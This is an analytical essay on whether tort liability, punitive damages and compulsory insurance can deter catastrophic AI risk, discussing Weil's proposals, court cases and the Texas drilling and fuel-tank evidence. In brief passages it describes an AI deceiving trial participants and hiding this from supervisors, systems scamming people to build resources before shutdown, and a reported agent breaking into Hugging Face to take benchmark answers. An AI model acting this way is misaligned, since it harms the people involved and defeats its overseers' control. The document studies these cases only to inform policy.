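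Johnson argues that judges who cannot check the science can examine how the scientists reached their conclusions, looking for bias, careless work and weak theory. The *Wilsonville* judges did something similar when they discounted an expert who had wrongly said there was no groundwater under the landfill. A court can also order a remedy narrower than a ban. The dissenting judge in *Boomer* would have given the plant 18 months to control its dust. In *Renken v. Harvey Aluminum* (1963), a federal court in Oregon let the plaintiffs study the best pollution controls in the world at the company's expense. A court could likewise make a developer pay for independent tests before a release.

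Speed is a harder problem. The *Wilsonville* trial court took nearly 15 months to reach judgment, and an AI developer might replace a model in that time. A plaintiff suing over a model would therefore need a preliminary injunction, and the judge would have to rule on it within days or weeks, with little time to learn the subject.

A public trial could also reveal trade secrets or show criminals how to misuse the model. Courts already deal with this by sealing documents and letting only lawyers and approved experts read them, but the public and other developers then learn less from the case.

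### What small cases can change

Courts can influence precautions against a catastrophe without hearing a case about one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Radio forecasts had warned of it, but the tugs had no working radios, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Although the dispute was over lost coal, the court's rule that following industry custom does not always protect a company applies to accidents of any size. An AI developer therefore cannot count on avoiding liability by showing that its rivals follow the same practices.

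A ruling can apply to more kinds of harm if the court states it broadly. A decision that a chatbot should recognise suicidal messages has little bearing on cyberattacks, but a decision that it is careless to cut short planned safety tests could apply to tests for any danger. Companies can prevent either ruling by settling, as Character.AI and Google did. Juries do not usually explain their verdicts, so other companies learn most from cases where a judge gives written reasons.

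A small case can also uncover documents about a much larger danger. Robert Bilott's first suit against DuPont was about dead cattle, but it led him to documents about PFOA in people's drinking water. But judges normally limit discovery to material relevant to the claim, so a family suing over harm to a chatbot user might not get to see the developer's tests of whether its model can help with weapons research.

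Statutes can define reasonable care before any accident happens. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the legally required lights was negligence in itself. Many states apply this rule when a safety law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred, while others treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. A law that required developers to follow their own safety frameworks might have the same effect, unless the legislature ruled that out.

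Courts also often let juries consider industry standards and a company's own safety rules, though neither is conclusive. If a developer promises an outside audit and then skips it, plaintiffs have an argument they would not have against a developer that promised nothing. This gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety frameworks vague. That reason would be weaker if courts followed *The T.J. Hooper* and found developers negligent for lacking a sensible safeguard, whether or not they had promised it.

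## Can punitive damages for small harms stand in for losses no one could pay?

A company that injures 100 people normally owes what those 100 people lost, even if the same mistake might have killed a million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to add punitive damages for the disaster the company risked. His proposal extends an older economic argument about when damages should exceed the harm.

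### Dividing by the chance of being held liable

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should then equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. Suppose a company does $10 million of harm and has a 25% chance of being held liable. If courts award only compensation, the company expects to pay $2.5 million. If they add $30 million in punitive damages, for a total of $40 million, it expects to pay the full $10 million. For medical negligence, where only 1% to 1.5% of injured patients receive money, the same rule would multiply awards by 67 to 100.

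Under this rule, a careless company that usually escapes liability would owe large punitive damages, while a callous one that every victim sues successfully would usually owe none. Under existing law, punitive damages depend instead on how badly the defendant behaved and sometimes on its wealth. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages against corporations punish the right people, because shareholders and customers often pay instead of the employees at fault. Like them, Calandrillo (2012) would award punitive damages where injurers can escape liability, even if they did nothing egregious.

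In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, 37 times their compensatory damages. Judge Richard Posner explained that without them the motel might profit from its misconduct, since few guests would sue over such a small injury.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

A company can also escape liability by causing more harm than it can pay for, or harm so great that the courts stop working. Multiplying the damages afterwards would achieve nothing. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed adding the expected cost of such a catastrophe to the damages for smaller accidents that the same conduct causes. In its simplest form,

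**extra award = (probability of catastrophe × its cost) ÷ probability of the payable accident**

Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, an expected loss of $10 million. If the release also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, adding $1 billion in punitive damages for that accident would make the developer bear the expected loss from the catastrophe, since 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. If the accident did $10 million of harm, punitive damages would be 100 times compensation.

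In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Punitive damages equal to that loss are split among the participants, so each receives $20 million, 200 times their compensation.

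That $2 billion award is correct only if such an accident was certain to happen. If the chance was 10%, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award should have been $20 billion.

Weil's full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can make this correction. It sets a plaintiff's punitive damages at

**S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

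The formula multiplies N, the expected uncollectable harm, by CP/CT, where CP is the plaintiff's own loss and CT is the payable harm that the conduct was expected to cause. In the $1 billion example, CT is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Dividing the victims' $10 million loss by CT gives 100, so the award is 100 times N, which is the same $1 billion. But Weil also writes that a jury could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did. CT would then be $10 million, and the award would fall to $10 million, a hundredth of what deterrence requires.

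The last fraction allocates more of the money to victims of the accidents most closely related to the catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average for all payable harms. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm by deceiving its supervisors and a 1% chance of causing the same amount through an arithmetic error. If preventing deception reduces the catastrophic risk in proportion and preventing arithmetic errors doesn't reduce it at all, victims of deception receive the whole $1 billion and victims of the arithmetic error receive only compensation.

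### Will a payable accident come first?

A developer has no reason to fear the extra award unless it expects an accident whose damages it could pay. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil said that the proposal needs only a high probability of one such accident before the catastrophe, and that it may need no actual accidents if the threat works well enough. He expects near misses from systems that pursue a narrow goal regardless of whether anyone catches them later, and from failed attempts to gain power. For example, a system might scam people online to build up resources before its operators shut it down.

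The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil accepts that some dangers may produce no near misses and that other policies would have to deal with those dangers. Biological weapons may be one such danger, since the first sign that a model has helped someone make a pathogen could be an epidemic.

Recent break-ins by AI systems show that small harms can sometimes be warnings of larger ones. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes how an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and took the answers to a benchmark, a fairly harmless theft. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, but a victim that hadn't noticed the break-in could not have sued.

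*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, finds signs that incidents are becoming less common per unit of use while the largest losses are growing. Total incidents could still rise as people use AI more. But if payable accidents became rarer relative to catastrophic risk, the extra award would have to grow. In the $1 billion example, cutting the chance of the payable accident from 1% to 0.1% would raise the award to $10 billion.

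### Would developers prevent only the small accidents?

In the clinical trial, the developer could investigate why its model deceives people, which might make the model safer everywhere. Or the developer could forbid the model to recruit patients, which would prevent the lawsuit but leave a deceptive model in use for other work.

The formula partly guards against this. If the developer halves the chance of the payable accident without reducing the chance of catastrophe, the extra award doubles to $2 billion and the expected payment remains $10 million. But a developer that eliminates the payable accident expects to pay nothing, and one with limited assets gains from suppressing such accidents well before it eliminates them. A developer with $5 billion can pay the full award only if the accident has at least a 0.2% chance of happening. If it reduces that chance to 0.02%, it expects to pay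 only $1 million for a $10 million risk.

Weil concedes that the cheapest precautions against accidents whose damages a developer could pay may do much less to reduce catastrophic risk, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Trout (2024) is more doubtful, arguing in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that accidents related to uninsurable risks may be hard to identify and that courts would estimate how the two are related erratically, so developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

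### Could the developer pay the award?

In the earlier $200 billion example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chose a $10 million safety regime under strict liability, although a $200 million regime was best for society. The table adds Weil's charge to that example, assuming that an accident the developer could pay for is equally likely under every regime. The charge covers only the part of the expected loss from the catastrophe that the developer could not pay. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last two columns include the cost of the regime and the developer's expected liability for the catastrophe itself.

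| Cost of safety regime | Expected uncollectable harm | Extra award if the accident has a 10% chance | Developer's total cost, 10% chance | Developer's total cost, 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,900 | 39,000 | 600 | 150 |
| 10 | 1,950 | 19,500 | 560 | 110 |
| 50 | 975 | 9,750 | 575 | 125 |
| 200 | 195 | 1,950 | 400 | 255 |

If the payable accident has a 10% chance of happening, the developer chooses the $200 million regime. The accident would bankrupt it under any cheaper regime, but under this one the award is just under $2 billion, which it can pay. The proposal therefore works here even though three of the four awards could not be collected.

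The proposal fails when the chance of a payable accident is 1%. Even under the best regime, the award would be $19.5 billion, so the accident would cost the developer everything it has whichever regime it chose. The developer therefore goes back to the $10 million regime. It switches to the better regime only when the chance of a payable accident exceeds about 7%, so for a company of this size the proposal depends on near misses being fairly common.

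### When experts differ a thousandfold

Suppose one expert in the $1 billion example puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at one in a billion. The first estimate supports an extra award of $1 billion, and the second supports $1 million.

Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, and must do so earlier and with less information. By the time of a trial, the court can learn about the system from how it failed. The jury would ask how likely a catastrophe would have seemed to a reasonable developer when it released this system, not how likely AI is to cause one in general. Weil suggests that specialists could list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. They should not raise their estimates just because the accident happened, since the developer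 could not have known that it would.

He also argues that large jury errors are acceptable as long as awards are correct on average. This holds only if the developer can pay every award. Suppose the correct award is $4 billion and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $7 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $5 billion can pay only $5 billion of the larger award, so it pays $3 billion on average.

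The jury must also put a dollar value on the catastrophe. Under Posner's valuation of human extinction, a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $600 million. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the value US regulators use, the expected loss is $80 billion. If the chance of an accident the defendant could pay for is 1%, dividing the expected loss by that chance gives an award of $60 billion under Posner's valuation and $8 trillion under the higher one.

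Juries may also resist this kind of calculation. Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman (2000) found in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* that people's punitive awards did not depend on how likely the injurer had been to escape detection. Polinsky and Shavell would have juries base their awards on that probability.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula, partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Damages would rise steeply with the number of warning signs from a checklist that were present in an accident. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and notes that many of the signs are matters of degree. He accepts that a legislature could enact a better formula, but thinks nobody yet knows how to produce one that is both accurate and easy to apply.

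### Malice, ratios and harm to strangers

Most US states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly serious misconduct. Weil compares recklessness to extreme negligence, so a developer that had taken ordinary precautions would usually owe no punitive damages. He thinks courts should drop the misconduct requirement but probably won't, since they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell either. Courts may not even accept strict liability for compensatory damages. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

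The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him, which reduced its value by $4,000. His lawyer asked for $4 million in punitive damages, or $4,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 such cars BMW had sold across the country. The jury awarded that amount, but Alabama's highest court cut it to $2 million. The US Supreme Court found even the reduced award excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct.

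In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million in compensation. It said few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, but left room for higher ratios when particularly egregious conduct causes little economic loss. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly on the ground that the insurer would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. This argument is close to Polinsky and Shavell's, but the Supreme Court said it had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Calandrillo argues that a ceiling of about ten times compensation makes no economic sense.

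A 9-to-1 limit would cut the $1 billion award to $90 million, and the developer would expect to pay $0.9 million for a $10 million risk. The ratio in Weil's proposal equals the expected catastrophic loss divided by the expected payable loss, so it exceeds 9 to 1 whenever catastrophes account for more than 90% of the expected harm. Weil believes most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes, so the limit would often apply where he thinks the extra award matters most.

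*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an even more direct obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case, though it may consider the danger to them in judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Nearly all of Weil's charge is for harm to people outside the case. (Oregon's highest court later upheld the widow's award again on other grounds, so a ratio of nearly 100 to 1 survived.)

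The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000. The main opinion considered the much larger harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused, and quoted the example of a man who fires into a crowd but breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. But in *Williams* the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. If a $10 trillion loss fell evenly on 340 million Americans, each would lose about $29,000. Counting that potential loss for 100 plaintiffs would add only $2.9 million to the harm with which courts compare punitive damages.

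Weil therefore puts more hope in legislatures. A state could abolish the malice requirement by statute, and he argues that a clear statute would answer some of the due process concerns by giving developers fair warning. But fair warning would not settle the objection in *Williams*, which was partly that a defendant cannot defend itself against claims by strangers to the lawsuit. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) shows that Weil still included punitive damages in his plan in February 2026. Current politics may favor the plan, since Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

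### Damages owed to society

The law professor Catherine Sharkey justifies large awards differently. In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003), she argued that part of a punitive award can compensate people outside the case whom the defendant also harmed. That money should then go to those people, or to a public fund if the harm was widespread. Some states, including Indiana and Oregon, already take a share of punitive awards. In 2002, Ohio's highest court sent much of a $30 million award against a health insurer to cancer research.

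Describing the award as compensation might avoid the rule in *Williams*, which concerns punishment. But Sharkey was writing about harm that had already happened, whereas in a near miss the wider public has lost nothing, so the charge Weil proposes looks more like a fee for taking a risk. Like Sharkey, Weil supports a public fund, and suggests putting part of the punitive damages into AI safety.

Giving most of the punitive damages to a fund would stop a few victims from collecting $1 billion for a $10 million injury, but it would also let the developer settle for less. Suppose a court awards $10 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages, and the fund takes 90% of the punitive damages. The victims keep $110 million and the developer pays $1.01 billion. Both sides would do better to settle for $300 million before the verdict. The fund would then get nothing, and the developer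 would pay less than a third of the intended amount. A legislature could prevent this by giving the fund a share of settlements or by requiring a judge to approve them.

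## Can compulsory insurance restore the incentive?

A firm can escape a judgment by going bankrupt, but it has to pay an insurance premium before anything has gone wrong. Compulsory liability insurance uses this difference by making cover for harm to others a legal condition of carrying on an activity. The insurer promises to pay victims up to a limit, so it has reason to protect its own capital by charging dangerous firms more, inspecting them, and refusing those that skip basic precautions. The firm's premium then covers harm it could otherwise have left to its victims.

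Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is only $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $100 in expected liability if they are uninsured, but $500 in premium if they are insured and the insurer notices the reduction. The law has to compel the purchase because people with few assets have little reason to insure voluntarily.

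### What the insurer can see

Suppose the law requires a firm to have z available for victims, counting its insurance and its own assets. If the insurer can observe the firm's spending on care, x, it can lower the premium as the firm becomes safer. The firm then minimises x + p(x)z, where p(x) is the chance of an accident. When z equals the whole harm, this sum is also the cost to society, so any firm that can afford the premium takes the best level of care.

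If the insurer cannot observe care, insurance makes firms less careful. The familiar reason is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A person with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 liability has $100,000 to lose without insurance, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of cover. Shavell adds a second reason, which is that the premium leaves people with less to lose if an accident would bankrupt them even with insurance. If the same person faces a $1 million liability and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover, an accident still takes everything they have, but that is now $170,000 instead of $200,000.

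The table shows both cases for the earlier developer, which had $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. Suppose liability is strict and the law requires $50 billion in assets and insurance combined, so the developer must buy about $45 billion of cover from an insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay out. In the last column, the insurer cannot tell the safety regimes apart and charges the premium for a 1% risk. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last three columns include the cost of the regime, any premium and the expected loss of the developer's remaining assets.

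| Cost of safety regime | Remaining risk | Total cost, no insurance | Total cost, premium follows the risk | Total cost, premium fixed at $455 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100 | 1,000 | 545 |
| 10 | 1% | 60 | 510 | 510 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 300 | 527 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 250 | 659 |

With an observant insurer, the developer chooses the $200 million regime, which is best for society. With a fixed premium, it chooses the $10 million regime, as it would without insurance. Victims of a disaster could then collect ten times as much, but the disaster would be no less likely.

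Even with an observant insurer, the developer adopts the $200 million regime only if the law requires at least $37.5 billion in total. A requirement of $8 billion is enough for the $50 million regime. An uninsured developer would have needed the same amounts in its own assets.

In the earlier evidence, drivers and company directors seemed to behave worse when insured, which fits the pessimistic half of the theory. Car insurers at the time could see a driver's record but not how the driver drove.

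Compulsory cover can also shut out people whose activity is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause. If the expected harm is $10,000, full cover would cost $10,000, which they may not have. Firms can usually borrow against future profits to pay the premium, so Shavell considers full cover desirable for them if insurers can observe how much care they take and the victims are not their own customers.

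If insurers cannot observe care, a simple minimum-asset rule may work better than compulsory insurance, because it leaves the firm's own money at stake. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costing 2.49 cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. A person with assets of 50 takes it, because it reduces their expected loss by 2.5. If the law makes that person buy insurance for the rest of the harm, the premium leaves them with less than 45 to lose, so the precaution saves them less than 2.25 and they skip it. But an asset rule excludes careful people who could have afforded a premium but lack the required assets.

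### Oil and gas drillers in Texas

In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas driller to provide a financial guarantee for environmental damage. Four-fifths of the drillers were small, with annual revenue below about $1.05 million. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the companies providing the guarantees based premiums on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for damage.

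Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by using its gradual introduction in Texas. Each driller had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the state had assigned the renewal months. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of drillers already under the rule with that of drillers not yet under it.

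About 10% of drillers would normally have left the industry that year. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* shows that the rule raised this rate by five to seven percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the share leaving rose from 16.5% the year before to 28.3%, while among the largest fifth it hardly changed. Output at the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5%.

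Most of that oil and gas production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The smallest 60% of firms transferred nearly 13% of their better leases to unrelated operators that year, compared with about 4% in the years before and after. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its value.

The environmental results were large:

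| Outcome | Change after the Texas law |
|---|---|
| Unplugged wells abandoned by departing firms, per lease | down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

Small drillers' violations fell noticeably while large drillers' did not, as one would expect if the rule mattered most to firms that could have escaped liability through bankruptcy. Boomhower also checked the other drilling rules that Texas changed in those two years and found them mostly procedural. The blowout figure is the least secure of the three because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, and he measured the decline from when the law passed, months before any driller had to comply. The law improved the industry partly by driving out the worst firms, so these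 figures overstate how much more careful the remaining firms became.

The Texas guarantee was a bond rather than ordinary insurance. Emerick (2025), testifying for New Mexico's oil industry in *Testimony of Douglas R. Emerick*, explained that a company that pays out on such a bond then seeks reimbursement from the driller. The driller therefore has little reason to take less care after buying one. Texas provides good evidence that firms behave better when a third party with money at stake has to approve them, but little evidence on whether insurers can overcome moral hazard.

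The guarantees were also too small. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that a company with 100 or more wells has to post $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, while plugging an abandoned well typically costs $20,000 to $40,000. The Texas Tribune (2025) counted nearly 8,900 inactive Texas wells whose owners had gone bankrupt or ceased to exist. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that companies had set aside less than 2% of the projected cleanup cost across the 15 states that produce nearly all US oil and gas.

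Drillers can still avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that US companies often sell wells that earn little, especially to firms with low revenue, and that the buyers are less likely to plug them. A $2,500 bond does little to discourage a sale that lets the seller avoid a $30,000 bill.

### Leaking fuel tanks

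Petrol stations store fuel underground, and old steel tanks rust. Cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn. From the late 1980s, US federal rules made station owners show that they could pay, usually by having $1 million of cover for each leak.

Many states protected the stations from this cost by insuring them through public funds. Owners paid about $100 a tank each year, whatever the tank's condition, and fuel taxes covered most of the rest. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to save its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its station owners had to buy private insurance.

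Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one insurer asked $185 a year to cover a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost an owner about $2,600 to $3,000 extra but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. In 1997, one insurer refused to cover a typical 1975 system of bare steel tanks.

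*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed about 236,000 tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana for 14 years. After Michigan's change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states, which had kept their public funds. This prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

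Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners started hiding leaks to avoid higher premiums, because regulators inspected 30% to 40% of sites in Michigan each year, owners had to have the ground checked when they removed a tank, and failing to report a suspected leak could cost $11,000 a day. Michigan also doesn't seem to have switched just when its leaks were likely to be low, since forecasters had expected it to have more leaks than its neighbours.

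The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it does not show that insured stations leaked less than uninsured ones would have. It does isolate risk-based pricing, the feature that mattered in Shavell's model. Under both systems someone other than the owner paid for most of the clean-up, but only the private insurers charged owners more for dangerous tanks. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) concludes that insurance can work here even where small firms escape fines through bankruptcy.

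### Why cyber insurance did less

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand insurance against hacking. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to strengthen its customers' security.

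Most cyber insurers set premiums according to a company's revenue and industry instead of its precautions, which is close to the fixed premium in the last column of the table above. They asked about security in long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Companies left many attacks unreported, so insurers had poor data, and hackers adapted their methods to new defences. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

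Fuel tanks were much easier to insure than cyber risks. An insurer can look up a tank's installation date and material, which stay the same for years, and there is no attacker trying to get around the tank's safeguards. Leaks at different stations are also mostly independent, while a flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of policyholders at once. And a station owner who could not afford the premium had to close or replace the tank, whereas companies bought cyber insurance by choice.

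Schwarcz and Wolff judge cyber insurance by how insurers behaved and don't compare insured with uninsured companies, so it may have done more good than they allow. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers now continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses and broadly agree on requiring certain controls. Trout adds that premiums based on a company's size still make it pay for doing more of a risky activity. This is a benefit because ordinary negligence law mostly ignores how much of an activity a company does. But such premiums give the company no reason to do the same amount more safely.

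### When insurers could make AI safer

Trout argues that if liability and the market already make a firm careful, insurance can only add moral hazard. Insurers can help when a firm's incentives have been weakened, as they may be at frontier AI developers by limited assets, overconfidence and racing against competitors. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who are not the developer's customers.

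Whether insurers help depends on how hard they work to control risk. They can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, adjust premiums, monitor behaviour, require safety standards, or refuse to pay when a company has been grossly negligent. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. How much effort insurers make depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

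Competition between insurers can work against safety, since one way to win customers is to charge too little and ask few questions. An insurer that covers a whole industry has better incentives. For example, making one house fireproof also makes the neighbouring houses safer, so a fire insurer covering most of the street gains from both effects. Similarly, an insurer covering every frontier developer would benefit from safety research that any one developer might leave to its rivals. Trout therefore favours a narrow mandate, for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, that leads to a single specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers.

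AI is easier to test than many new risks. An insurer can attack a model and see how it responds, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. But the results go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that insurers cannot start with a little cover and expand it as claims data accumulate, as they usually do, because the systems change faster than the data arrive. It recommends basing premiums on safety tests instead of claims data.

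Weil and Arnold (2025) emphasise in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance has to rest on liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If 15% of harms lead to a successful suit, a fair premium for full cover reflects only 15% of the harm. Compulsory cover can therefore make up for a firm's limited assets, but not for victims' difficulty in proving who hurt them. For example, life insurers, who had to pay whenever a worker died, stopped covering asbestos workers by the 1920s. A manufacturer's liability insurer had much less to fear, since few victims sued successfully before 1973.

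Insurers may even prefer that evidence of negligence stay hidden. Trout describes how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating such evidence. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but also less likely to learn from the attack. Trout proposes disclosure laws and, for AI catastrophes, liability without fault, which would give insurers less to gain from arguing about blame.

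### Insurers as verifiers

Gabriel Weil, who proposed the punitive damages discussed earlier, wants insurers to check whether AI developers are safe. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that an insurer would be stricter than an auditor the developer chose and paid, because the insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous company. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay, but it would not have to decide which models were safe.

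The insurer could hire the same specialists an auditor would. It would cover the whole developer and renew the policy each year, but a major new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. The insurer would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine. That would partly offset developers' temptation, described earlier, to avoid looking for dangers.

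Supporters of private auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of products. Weil replies that its history supports the case for insurers, because fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894. Electricity was new, and they needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned down. Weil's own model is car insurance. American car insurers pay for crashes, and they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. However, fires and car crashes are common enough for insurers to discover their mistakes. An insurer that badly underpriced a disaster with a 1% yearly chance would probably go 20 years without a claim, and would take customers from its rivals in the meantime. Weil is right that insurers who underprice a risk eventually pay for it, but for rare accidents those losses may come very late.

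He concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme risks at all. An insurer facing a loss far beyond its capital is judgment-proof, like its customer, and has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and a separate 0.1% chance of causing $200 billion. The expected harm is $210 million. An insurer that covers at most $1 billion expects to pay only $11 million, of which just $1 million comes from the catastrophe. If the developer halves the risk of catastrophe, it prevents $100 million of expected harm but lowers its premium by only $500,000.

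Weil would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for the dangers that premiums leave out. He also argues that much the same precautions prevent both the losses a developer could pay for and those it couldn't. The weakened safeguards and failed containment system that contributed to the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face support his argument, because they could also contribute to a much worse accident. But the overlap is smaller for some dangers. An insurer worried about stolen data has good reason to check a developer's containment and much less reason to check whether the developer's model can help design a pathogen.

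### What developers can buy

At present, insurers are mostly trying to avoid AI. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's proposed wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Many insurers are only securing the option to exclude AI claims. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording confirmed it was also preparing exclusions for AI agents.

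Until exclusions take effect, many ordinary business policies cover AI accidents because they do not mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI cover, finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is of this "silent" kind. Silent cover is bad for safety because the customer is insured without paying a premium that reflects the risk. An exclusion removes that moral hazard if the company can pay its own damages, but otherwise it mainly leaves victims with less to collect.

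Specialist policies exist but are small:

| Who is insured | Reported maximum cover |
|---|---|
| Customers of Armilla AI | $25 million |
| Customers of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $50 million |
| OpenAI, for emerging AI risks | about $300 million |

By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. CSIS reports that both companies have considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use captives for some risks. A captive keeps most of the risk within the group unless it buys outside cover, and it can hardly inspect its parent independently. Trout would therefore not let developers use a captive to satisfy an insurance mandate.

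Insurance of $300 million would not change the choice of the developer with $5 billion. About $3 billion would move it from the $10 million safety regime to the $50 million one, if the premium reflected the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that limits in the billions will be achievable for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate on incident data, safety standards and models of large losses. For the most extreme dangers, it suggests other arrangements, including catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

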